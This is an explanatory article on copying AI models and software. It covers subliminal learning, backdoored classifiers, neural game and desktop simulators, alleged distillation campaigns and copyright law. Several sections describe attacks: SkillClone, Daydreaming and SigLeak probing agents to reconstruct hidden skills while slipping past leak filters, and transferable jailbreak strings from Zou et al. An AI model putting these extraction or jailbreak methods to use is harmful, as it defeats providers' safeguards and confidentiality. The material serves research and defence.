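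A model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0, shows how this can happen. Its tendency to write a certain number is *a* + *b*, and its tendency to favour cats is *a*. Training the target to favour cats raises *a* to 1, which also raises its tendency to write the number to 1. The copy starts from the same parameters but is trained only on the numbers the target writes. To match the target's tendency to write the number, training raises *a* and *b* equally until each is 0.5, which also raises the copy's tendency to favour cats from 0 to 0.5.

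Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result. Let Δ be a small change to the target's parameters from the shared starting point, and let the matrix *J* describe how each parameter affects the outputs on some unrelated input. The target's outputs on that input change by approximately *J*Δ. A small training step that brings the copy's outputs closer, measured by squared error, moves its parameters in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ, and

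$$\Delta\cdot(J^{\top}J\Delta)=\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

The step therefore never points away from the target's change, whatever the input is about. In the example, the copy's liking for cats would have stayed at 0 if it had depended on a third parameter that did not affect the numbers. Two models that start with different parameters may differ in which parameters affect which behaviours, so the result does not apply to them.

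The proof covers a change in the target's parameters, but an instruction to love cats does not change them. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such an instruction acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations. Fine-tuning on the target's number sequences gave the copy a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the target while it was writing, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. But for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector did not make the model prefer the animal, and the preference did not transfer either.

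### When the effect appears

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is fragile. They fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to each matrix. The addition is the product of two narrow matrices, and their width, called the rank, limits the changes it can make. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an addition of rank 8 has 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

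Transfer also depended on the prompt. The copy that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers was given the same general instruction as in training, which told it that it was Qwen. Without that instruction, it mentioned wolves in 12.9% of its answers. A test that used a different instruction could therefore miss most of the preference.

Transfer does not require LoRA. Tang and colleagues found it in a small model after training all the parameters with a simple algorithm that Blank and colleagues had found ineffective. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also reports transfer without LoRA. It adds a steering vector directly to the target, which passes on preferences more reliably than an instruction does and can also transfer specific multi-word phrases. A study by Feng, Springer and colleagues, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), may reconcile these results. It found that transfer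 is usually absent when all the parameters can change freely, but can be strong when LoRA or a penalty on the loss limits the changes. More training data also strengthened transfer.

The requirement that a copy and its target share a starting model has also turned out to be less strict than it seemed. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting parameters, and their proof seemed to explain why. Tang and colleagues tested this with two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, whose training histories are public. They compared each copy with controls trained on numbers from a target without the preference. The table shows how many copies were more likely than every control to name the animal, and the median rise in probability among those copies alone.

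| Target and copy | Copies above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can therefore occur without a shared start, but most copies without one showed no clear effect, and the typical rise was small even among the copies that showed a clear one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the copy's general language ability.

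On-policy distillation transferred preferences more widely, in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The copy's text contained no animal names, but the copy still learned from the probabilities the target assigned to them. In experiments that used only the target's ten most likely tokens at each position, leaving animal names out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer. Much of the transfer therefore came from the probabilities of animal names, which a filter that checked only the text would have missed.

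A copy trained on a commercial model's text is less likely to acquire that model's hidden preferences, because the copy usually starts from a different, open model. The risk is higher when a company trains one version of its own model on another version's output, because both may share a starting point. The new version could still acquire a trait even if the company removed every mention of it from the training text.

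## How copying software differs from imitating a learned model

The parcel depot's program and the learned sorter trained on its records both label a parcel "heavy" if it weighs 41 kg or more. A learner who sees only these outputs cannot tell which sorter a programmer wrote and which was trained, so any method that copies one will also copy the other. Software and learned models usually call for different methods because they usually behave differently, though each of these differences has exceptions.

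### When small errors matter

A gzip compressor ends each file with a checksum, a number calculated from the original data. If a copy of the program gets one bit of the checksum wrong, the standard decompression tool reports an error, even if every other byte is correct. Even a copy that gets each byte right 99.99% of the time, independently, produces an entirely correct 10,000-byte file only 37% of the time. By contrast, when a copy of an image classifier mislabels one photograph, the others are unaffected, so a copy with 95% fidelity still gives the same label as the original to about 950 photographs in every 1,000.

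How much error a copy can have depends on what people or other programs do with its output. Some copies of software, like many copies of learned models, are useful even when they are slightly wrong. Renda and colleagues' imitation of a processor simulator was off by 9.1%, which may be accurate enough for choosing the faster of two routines. A copy of a face-recognition model that controls a door needs to be more exact, because one disagreement with the original can let a stranger in.

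### Hidden branches and random answers

A program can switch to completely different behaviour at a single input value. A neural classifier's probabilities usually change gradually, so a learner who sees them can tell when an input is close to the border between two classes. But a learned model can also contain a hidden switch. In 2017, Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg trained a road-sign classifier that worked normally except that it classified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. A learner who sends only ordinary photographs of signs will not discover this behaviour, and the copy will probably not reproduce it.

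Looking for the trigger may not help either. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed how to add a trigger to any classifier using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model's output differs from the original's, however they choose their queries. The learner has the same problem as with the program that responds to one secret 64-bit number.

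For a deterministic program, one mismatch proves that the copy is not functionally equivalent. But if a target answers at random, "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, even a perfect copy will agree with it on only 58% of queries on average, so the learner has to compare how often each answer occurs. Both software and learned models can be random or deterministic. Language models usually sample their answers, and some programs deal cards at random, but an image classifier normally gives the same answer every time for the same image.

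### Neural networks that imitate software

An image classifier processes each photograph separately, but a program's response often depends on hidden state left by earlier events. Several groups have tested whether a network can learn this state from the program's screen alone.

*Learning to Simulate Dynamic Environments with GameGAN* (2020) describes a network that learns to reproduce a game from recordings of the screen and the player's actions. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the network simulated Pac-Man and the shooting game DOOM, but its training was too unstable for it to be much use in training other AI systems.

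Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, went much further with DOOM. They first trained an agent to play the game and recorded its sessions. A second network, GameNGen, then learned to generate the next frame from the previous frames and the player's actions. A person can play the simulation at 20 frames per second. Raters who compared short clips of the simulation and the real game did only slightly better than chance at telling them apart, even after five minutes of simulated play. However, the raters only watched the clips, so they could not test what the simulation remembered.

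Valevski and colleagues also compared predicted frames with real ones and reported a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 29.4 decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 255, the formula is

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMSE}},$$

where RMSE is the root-mean-square error, so the typical error was about 9. This measure says little about whether the game's state is right. Suppose a frame of 320 by 240 pixels is perfect except for one digit of the ammunition count, which covers 150 pixels that are each wrong by 100. That frame would score about 35 decibels, better than GameNGen's average, although the player has the wrong number of bullets.

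The network can read the ammunition count from the last frame, but the state of a room the player has left is no longer on the screen. GameNGen works from about three seconds of play, so after the player spends a minute elsewhere, it has no record of which enemies the player killed in that room. The original program stores this in memory. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes a similar distinction between DOOM, which supplied the rules and states behind the training data, and the learned simulator, which generates the visual continuation.

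Desktop software hides more of its state than a game does, because one window can cover another. *NeuralOS* (Rivard, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore tracks the state of an Ubuntu desktop with a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers from each step to the next, and draws the screen with a second network. The recurrent network also has to handle delays, since Firefox could take up to 30 frames, or two seconds, to open. To stop errors from building up, the researchers sometimes replaced the latest real frame in training with one the model had generated. On-policy distillation addresses the same problem.

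The researchers also found that recordings of sensible use were not enough to train NeuralOS. An AI agent had produced realistic recordings by exploring the desktop, but it nearly always clicked a window's close button after moving the pointer there, so the network learned to close the window without a click. Passive observation has this weakness, and the researchers reduced it by adding recordings of random mouse movements and key presses, which separated the movement from the click. The final data contained 120,000 random recordings and only 2,000 from the agent, each 30 seconds long. NeuralOS still modelled typing poorly.

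Typing matters more in a terminal, where one wrong character can change a command. For *Neural Computers*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a video model on about 1,100 hours of public terminal recordings, and another on scripted sessions. The models produced readable text and plausible short command sequences, but were unreliable at arithmetic. Better prompts raised the score on arithmetic tests from 4% to 83%. The researchers take this as evidence that the models are good at drawing what a prompt describes rather than at calculating. They tested the models only on recorded inputs, not in live use. A copied terminal can score well on most image measures and still be useless to someone who needs a correct sum.

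### Extracting an automaton from a network

Copying can also go from a network to an explicit program. In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav used L* to extract finite automata from recurrent networks that accept or reject strings. They could answer any output query by running the network on the string. For equivalence queries, they grouped the network's internal lists of numbers into a few regions and treated each region as a state, which gave them a second, rough automaton to compare with the one from L*.

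When the two automata disagreed about a string, the researchers ran the network on it. If the L* automaton was wrong, the string was a counterexample. Otherwise the grouping was too coarse, so they split a region. The method needs more than black-box access because it reads the network's internal numbers.

One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and scored 100% on its training and test data. The extraction soon found strings that the network wrongly accepted, such as "25.net", which has no @ sign. The extracted automaton therefore described what the network did, including errors the test set had missed. The method works best when a small automaton can describe the network's behaviour. For example, no finite automaton can check brackets nested to any depth, so one extracted from a network trained on that task can be right only up to some depth.

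### Rules hidden inside a language-model agent

Some targets are part software and part learned model. An agent skill is a package of instructions, scripts and data that a language-model agent loads for a particular kind of task. A company can host the agent, publish only the skill's name and a short description, and keep the files secret. In *Behavioral Skill Reconstruction*, Hua, Xu and Li (2026) tried to recover such skills with an attack called SkillClone, which gives the agent ordinary tasks and never asks for the files.

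They explain it with an invented skill that sorts documents into urgent (1), review (2) and normal (3). The public description mentions content and word count but not the rules. The learner sends these probes:

| Document | Words | Priority | What the learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "server outage" | 300 | 1 | some phrases make a document urgent |
| "server reboot" | 300 | 1 | this phrase does too |
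| "budget review" | 500 | 3 | 500 words are not enough for priority 2 |
| "budget review" | 501 | 2 | the limit is "more than 500" |
| "quarterly report" | 600 | 3 | length alone is not enough |

The first two probes keep the length fixed to isolate one factor, the next two search for a boundary, and the last tests how rules combine. SkillClone can also increase a factor step by step, vary overlapping factors separately, or test every entry in a table.

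A language model then writes several candidate programs that fit the answers. SkillClone runs them on new documents and compares the results with the agent's. For example, if a candidate wrongly uses "at least 500 words", it returns 2 for a 500-word document headed "budget approval", while the agent returns 3. The language model repairs the program and the cycle repeats. SkillClone keeps the version that agrees with the agent most often on a separate set of inputs. This resembles oracle-guided synthesis, but a language model proposes the alternatives instead of a solver, so the surviving program is not guaranteed to be the only one that fits.

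### How much SkillClone recovered

Hua and colleagues tested 30 skills with deterministic rules, nine from a benchmark and 21 from public collections. They included a skill only if it clearly improved at least one model's answers. They usually allowed 82 queries for each of the 21 public skills. In a sample of runs, the attacking model's own fees cost about one US cent per attack.

SkillClone did best when the target agent used DeepSeek-Flash as its model. It beat a trivial baseline, such as always giving the most common answer, on 18 of the 21 skills, and its copies gave the correct result for 81.5% of new inputs on average. This test used 162 answered inputs per skill, about twice the usual number. With two other models, SkillClone beat the baseline on 16 and 17 skills. A copy can beat this baseline without being very accurate, but some copies were exact, including one of a procedure for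 planning a drone's flight path.

Prior knowledge explains less of the attacker's success here than it may in ProgramBench. When the attacker wrote copies from the public descriptions alone, 15 of the 21 did no better than the baseline. One exception was a skill for counting working days, where knowing common conventions was enough to score 73.3%.

The failures had six different causes, which the researchers identified by changing one part of the attack at a time.

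| Skill | What went wrong | Score | Effect of removing the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting malicious traffic | probes too coarse to find the cut-offs | 50% | 96–100% with systematic sweeps |
| District bonuses in the game Civilization VI | description omitted one factor | about 60% | 100% when told the factor |
| Manufacturing fault codes | 24 probes revealed 3 of 230 entries | 0% | needs many more queries |
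| Colouring map features | could not infer the arithmetic | 28–35% | 100% when the agent showed its working |
| Powerlifting scores | chose the wrong published formula | about 0% | solved by naming the formula |
| Controlling a roller machine | agent answered half the probes wrongly | 0% | 100% with correct answers |

Whether the powerlifting copy counted as correct depended heavily on how much error was allowed. The attacker used the Wilks formula, while the skill used a newer one called DOTS. The two agree to about 1% for lifters between 60 and 125 kg, so the copy looked right when SkillClone checked it against the agent, but it failed almost completely when scored on exact matches.

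With the roller machine, the target could be either the skill's written rules or the agent's answers. Hua and colleagues scored copies against the rules. A copy with high fidelity to the agent would repeat its mistakes and so be a poor copy of the rules. This problem doesn't arise with an ordinary program, which carries out its code exactly.

The agent's randomness mattered less. The researchers raised the target model's sampling temperature, which makes its answers more varied. The average score on eight skills was 67% at temperature 0, 62% at 0.6 and 65% at 1.0. Asking each question three times and taking the most common answer did not raise the averages. Scores varied so much between skills that the researchers could have missed a moderate effect.

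### Daydreaming and SigLeak

Two other studies attacked hidden skills at about the same time. *Daydreaming* (Tsai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also used only the agent's final answers and returned files, but tried to rebuild the whole package, including instructions and scripts. The attack drafts several versions of the skill, runs each on the attacker's own agents to predict what it would produce, and sends the target a task only if the predictions differ. It used about 32 queries per skill.

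Researchers installed the copied skills on a separate model and measured how many intermediate checks it passed on five new tasks. The model passed 56.6% without a skill and 84.3% with the original skills. Copies taken from an agent running Kimi K3 closed 86.8% of that gap, compared with 71.6% for Claude Opus 5 and only 35.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Adaptive questions had a mixed advantage. For two of the three targets, the model completed more tasks in full, but passed fewer checks, when its skills were copied by a simpler attack that fixed all its questions in advance.

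Tsai and colleagues prove that no such attack can guarantee recovery of the exact files, because a skill may contain text that never affects any result. Their copies differed from the originals by far more than such text. The set copied from Claude Opus 5 contained about 1% of the originals' exact constants.

*Agent Skills Matter* (Geng, He and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the learner can also see the agent's intermediate steps, such as the tools it uses. Its attack, SigLeak, sends each task twice, the second time with an instruction not to use any skills, and attributes recurring differences to the hidden skill. The copied skills raised success rates by an average of 6.88 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for the originals. But skills that a language model wrote from the task description alone raised them by 3.25 points. The copies also matched the originals' specific rules poorly.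 Their F1 score, which combines the share of the original rules recovered with the share of the copied rules that were correct, was 22.8%, against 18.3% for the skills written from the description alone. Much of the benefit therefore came from general knowledge of how to do such tasks.

### Filters that look for stolen text

Providers have mostly tried to stop customers from persuading an agent to print its files. In Geng and colleagues' tests, a short instruction not to disclose the skill stopped a direct extraction attack of this kind from recovering anything useful, but SigLeak still worked.

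Hua and colleagues tested two filters on queries from their own attack. The first flags suspicious requests, and the second blocks answers that share too many words with the skill's text. Together they caught all four direct requests for the files. Of SkillClone's 252 probes, the first filter flagged 17 and the second blocked none of the answers. At the first filter's rate, an attacker sending 82 queries would trigger five or six flags. A provider could notice this by counting flags per customer, provided that honest customers trigger far fewer. The researchers applied the filters to recorded queries and did not rerun the attack with the flagged ones refused.

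Making the public description vaguer had little effect overall. With the milder rewrite, copies of three of the 21 skills were at least 20 points worse and copies of four were at least 20 points better. The improvements may have occurred because a vague description led the attacker to explore more widely.

Tsai and colleagues added four more defences and reported that none of them lowered both measures of copying success. This is weak evidence that the added defences don't work, because the copies made without them passed only 39.5% of the checks, fewer than the model passed with no skill at all. The defences therefore had little success to prevent.

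### Differences of kind and of degree

Tolerance of error, abrupt branches, hidden state and randomness occur in both software and learned models, though to varying degrees and not equally often. The number of random tests needed to check a copy does not depend on which kind of target was copied.

A copy in code differs in kind from a copy in weights because the two allow different repairs. Changing "at least 500" to "more than 500" in the document sorter alters its behaviour only for documents of exactly 500 words, and anyone can see this by reading the line. Retraining a network to correct the same answer changes parameters that affect many other inputs, so the copier has to test those inputs again. But the copier can choose the form. Valevski and colleagues turned a hand-written game into weights, and Weiss and colleagues turned a trained network into an automaton.

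The better form for a copy usually depends on whether the target's behaviour has a short description. A skill or a command-line tool follows rules that somebody wrote down, so a compact program can reproduce it, even if the learner fails to find that program. There may be no such program for a network that tells finches from sparrows. This too is a matter of degree. The manufacturing skill consisted of written rules, but SkillClone failed to reproduce it because it included 230 arbitrary table entries. The parcel sorter was learned, yet one line of code can reproduce it.

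## What copied models are used for, and the campaigns on record

How good a copy has to be depends on its purpose. A company selling a rival product needs a copy that gives good answers, and gains nothing by repeating the target's mistakes. Someone looking for inputs that break the target needs a copy that shares the target's weaknesses, even if it is otherwise mediocre.

### A cheaper rival product

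In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 answers and used them to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Training cost less than $100 more. In a small blind comparison, raters preferred the copy, Alpaca, about as often as they preferred OpenAI's model. Much of the resemblance was probably in style, as Gudibande and colleagues later found with copies of ChatGPT.

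Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of using Claude's answers to train their own models on an industrial scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it alleged that one of them, MiniMax, had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude. The answers are attractive because they are cheap. In 2025, Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet models cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. As a rough estimate, a coding query with 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost 7.5 cents, and 13 million of them just under $1 million. The buyer still needs a pre-trained model that can learn from the answers, and that model usually costs far more.

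The target's answers can be used for more than imitation, including to build a rival product that deliberately differs from the target. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a checklist, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked for "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to steer away from such topics.

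In some cases the alleged copier sold the target model's answers as its own. In its September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic says Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days. The customers thought Kimi had written the replies. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and used them to train its own models.

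### A private test bench

An attacker who experiments on the target has to pay for every query, and the owner may notice. It is cheaper and safer to search on a copy and send the target only the promising inputs, as Papernot and colleagues did with image classifiers.

In 2020, Eric Wallace, Mitchell Stern and Dawn Song sent sentences to the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran and trained copies on the results. The copies came within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. The researchers then used the copies to search for small changes to a sentence that would spoil its translation, and tried them on the real services. In one case, a sentence that mentioned 102°F came out in German with 22°C. Other inputs made a service drop part of a sentence or produce vulgar language.

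Andy Zou and colleagues (2023) found similar transfer between chatbots. They searched for strings of text that made open models comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models. When they tried several strings on each request, GPT-3.5 complied with 86.6% of the requests, Google's PaLM-2 with 66.0%, GPT-4 with 46.9% and Anthropic's Claude 2 with 2.1%. One of the open models, Vicuna, had been trained on ChatGPT conversations, which the researchers suggested might explain the high success rate against OpenAI's models. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Vicuna was not a copy of PaLM-2, yet PaLM-2 was more vulnerable than GPT-4. Adversarial inputs often transfer between models that are not copies of each other, so a successful transfer is weak evidence that a copy has high fidelity.

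### Private data

A copy can also help an attacker learn about the people in the target's training data. In 2015, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues showed how to reconstruct a recognisable face from a face-recognition model by adjusting an image until the model assigned a high probability to a particular person. With black-box access, doing this for all 40 people one such model was trained to recognise would have taken more than 800,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues instead copied the model with about 41,000 queries, then reconstructed the faces from the copy without querying the target again.

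A copy can leak information about the target's training data, even though it learns only from the target's answers. In 2023, Matthew Jagielski and colleagues tested this with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They found that distillation alone gave only limited protection. The attack could succeed even if the copier had never sent the target any of the target's training records, because the target's answers to similar inputs still reflected them. It worked best when the copier's data resembled the target's.

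The campaigns that Anthropic describes also exposed the copiers' own customers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their users' conversations into Claude. Xiaomi's included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages. The requests that Moonshot forwarded included one from an engineer whose messages contained live passwords for several large Chinese companies, and one from a user analysing surveillance footage of a single person. If the account is right, all this text went to a foreign company without the customers' knowledge, and that company's investigators later examined it.

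### Abilities without the safeguards

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or attack computer systems. By September, it said more definitely that the safeguards "do not transfer". According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that distillation lets foreign actors deliberately strip out security protocols.

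Part of Anthropic's claim must be true, because some safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers on the provider's servers, and a copy trained on the answers does not include them. A copy can, however, learn the target's habit of refusing dangerous requests if the learner asks dangerous questions and trains on the refusals. Gudibande and colleagues found that their copies of ChatGPT wrote less toxic text than the LLaMA models they were built from. But a learner who wants programming ability will mostly ask about programming, and the target is unlikely to refuse those questions.

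Independent evaluations show weak safeguards in some of the accused companies' models. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania sent 50 harmful requests to DeepSeek's R1, using an automated method to get round its refusals. R1 complied with all of them. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested a later version of R1 using a common technique for getting round refusals. That version complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The Center is independent of Anthropic but, as a US government body, hardly neutral between American and Chinese companies.

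Neither evaluation shows that distillation caused the weakness. In the Cisco tests, Meta's Llama 3.1 complied with 96% of the requests, and nobody had accused Meta of copying a rival's model. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 86%, so if R1 did learn from GPT-4o, the copying could have removed little protection by this measure. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues also found in 2023 that fine-tuning a model can weaken its refusals even when the examples are harmless. To isolate the effect of copying, researchers would have to fine-tune one model on Claude's answers and a second on similar data from another source, then compare how often each refused.

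Anthropic also says it found in its own research that a distilled model could help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. This is plausible because general reasoning is useful in many fields, but Anthropic does not describe the experiments or give results.

### What the American companies have alleged

OpenAI began raising concerns privately shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, it sent a letter to the US House committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. According to a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI also said in the letter that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had hidden the source of their requests, and that employees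 had written code to collect outputs for distillation. Computer Weekly, in *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, quotes a broader claim from the letter, that Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting reasoning traces to combining synthetic data, data cleaning and reinforcement learning.

Eleven days later, Anthropic made its first detailed accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it wrote to two senators about Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. The letter alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The September report added more companies and much larger numbers.

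| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | reported February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Moonshot | reported February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | reported February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
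| Zhipu (Z.AI outside China) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |

DeepSeek was the best known of the three companies named in February but accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. In July, by Anthropic's count, it averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day. Not all of the exchanges produced new training examples. Some were customers' requests that DeepSeek or Moonshot had forwarded, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic does not say how many exchanges did produce new examples.

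The companies mostly reached Claude through resellers, which used many false or stolen identities to get round Anthropic's ban on customers in China. A learner can also use other people's conversations with the target instead of querying it. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors who had recorded such conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect them.

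Anthropic says it identified the companies it accused in February from internet addresses, technical details of the requests, and in some cases information from other firms. It says the details of some Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Such evidence could settle the question, but Anthropic has not published the records, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It competes with these companies, and in the February post it argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

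Google's threat intelligence group published a report on the same day as OpenAI's letter. It described one campaign in which someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its reasoning, apparently to reproduce that ability in languages other than English. In April, Yusuf Mahmood cited the report in testimony to the House committee when he listed Google among the American companies that had accused Chinese firms. The report supports that statement less strongly than his testimony suggests, because it attributes extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world and doesn't name any of them.

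### Checking the government's advisory

In July 2026, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). In September, three US agencies published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy.

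In their section on DeepSeek, the agencies list twelve American models from which DeepSeek took data "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before at least eight of the twelve existed. The list makes sense only if "R1 and V3" also includes later versions, which DeepSeek sold under similar names.

| Model on the agencies' list | Released | First version of R1 or V3 to appear afterwards |
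|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp, the same day |

Later DeepSeek versions explain some of the list but not all of it. DeepSeek probably could not have collected data from Claude Sonnet 4 and trained R1-0528 on it within six days, so any such data more likely went into V3.1. The first version that could realistically have used data from Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the finished V3.2, released in December 2025. Three of the listed models came out in August and September, so DeepSeek cannot have used them by "mid-2025", whichever version it was training. The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names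 OpenAI did not use. The agencies may mean GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025.

The campaigns may still have happened despite these errors, but most of the list is irrelevant to the original R1, the model that alarmed investors and politicians in January 2025. A reader who takes the section at face value would conclude that R1 was built from Claude, but the dates rule this out for every Claude model on the list.

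The list for Moonshot raises other doubts. It includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download under a permissive licence, so training on its outputs is no evidence of theft. The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Anthropic's report of the same month says Moonshot sent requests mostly to Claude Opus, and describes Fable as a model that Zhipu tried to copy and gave up on. The two documents do not support each other on this point, though Anthropic may not have published everything it knew.

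The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. But DeepSeek had already stated in its V3 technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

### Replies and doubts

DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's letter. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the accusation in 2025, when *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1. Its researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which contained answers written by those models. If so, R1 may have learned a little from ChatGPT without DeepSeek having sent it a query.

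China's government rejected the American claims. It also promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to contain Chinese developers, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The same article cites a *South China Morning Post* report that the American company Thinking Machines had used other companies' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its own. Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K2.5, so other companies can use its outputs without creating false accounts.

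Some researchers doubt that DeepSeek needed copied data. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, could not rule out that DeepSeek had used some, but he pointed out that other laboratories had followed its published method and reached very high performance with reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek also reported a sharp rise in AIME scores during its own reinforcement learning, which fits this view.

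The agencies infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, but scale alone cannot show this. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic reported in February averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 300 million tokens, or about 0.002% of that. But a small amount of well-chosen data can have a large effect late in training, as the 1,000 traces behind s1 did, and billions of tokens of reasoning could matter a lot at that stage. Measuring their contribution would require training the same model with and without them, which only the accused companies can do.

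*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported in November that Z.AI had missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5. One unnamed person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that is right, the delay is indirect evidence that Z.AI had been relying on copied data to some extent. But Z.AI released another model, GLM-5.4, in the same week, so it could still make progress. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, but its concern was losing access to computing power overseas.

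The combined evidence makes it likely that several of these companies trained on large quantities of American models' answers. It does not show that their models would have been much worse without those answers.

### Copying software by observing it

Courts have a clearer position on ordinary programs. SAS Institute, an American company, sells statistical software that runs programs written in the company's own language. World Programming, a British company, cloned the software's behaviour by hand and for profit. It bought copies of a version for learners, studied how that version behaved, and wrote a system that could run the same programs, all without access to SAS's source code.

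SAS sued in England, and the case went to the European Court of Justice. In *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012), the court held that copyright does not protect a program's functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files. It reasoned that protecting functionality would let a company monopolise ideas. Copyright still covers the source code and may cover text in the manual, so a copier can reproduce what a program does but risks infringement by copying its documentation.

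The court also relied on a rule that is now in Article 5(3) of the EU's 2009 software directive. Anyone with the right to use a copy of a program may observe, study or test how it works to determine the ideas behind it, as long as they do so while running the program in ways their licence permits. A contract term that forbids this has no effect.

World Programming lost a case in the United States over the same conduct. A North Carolina jury found in 2015 that it had broken the software licence and obtained it by fraud, and the court tripled the damages, bringing the award to about $79 million. The case depended on what World Programming had promised when it acquired the software.

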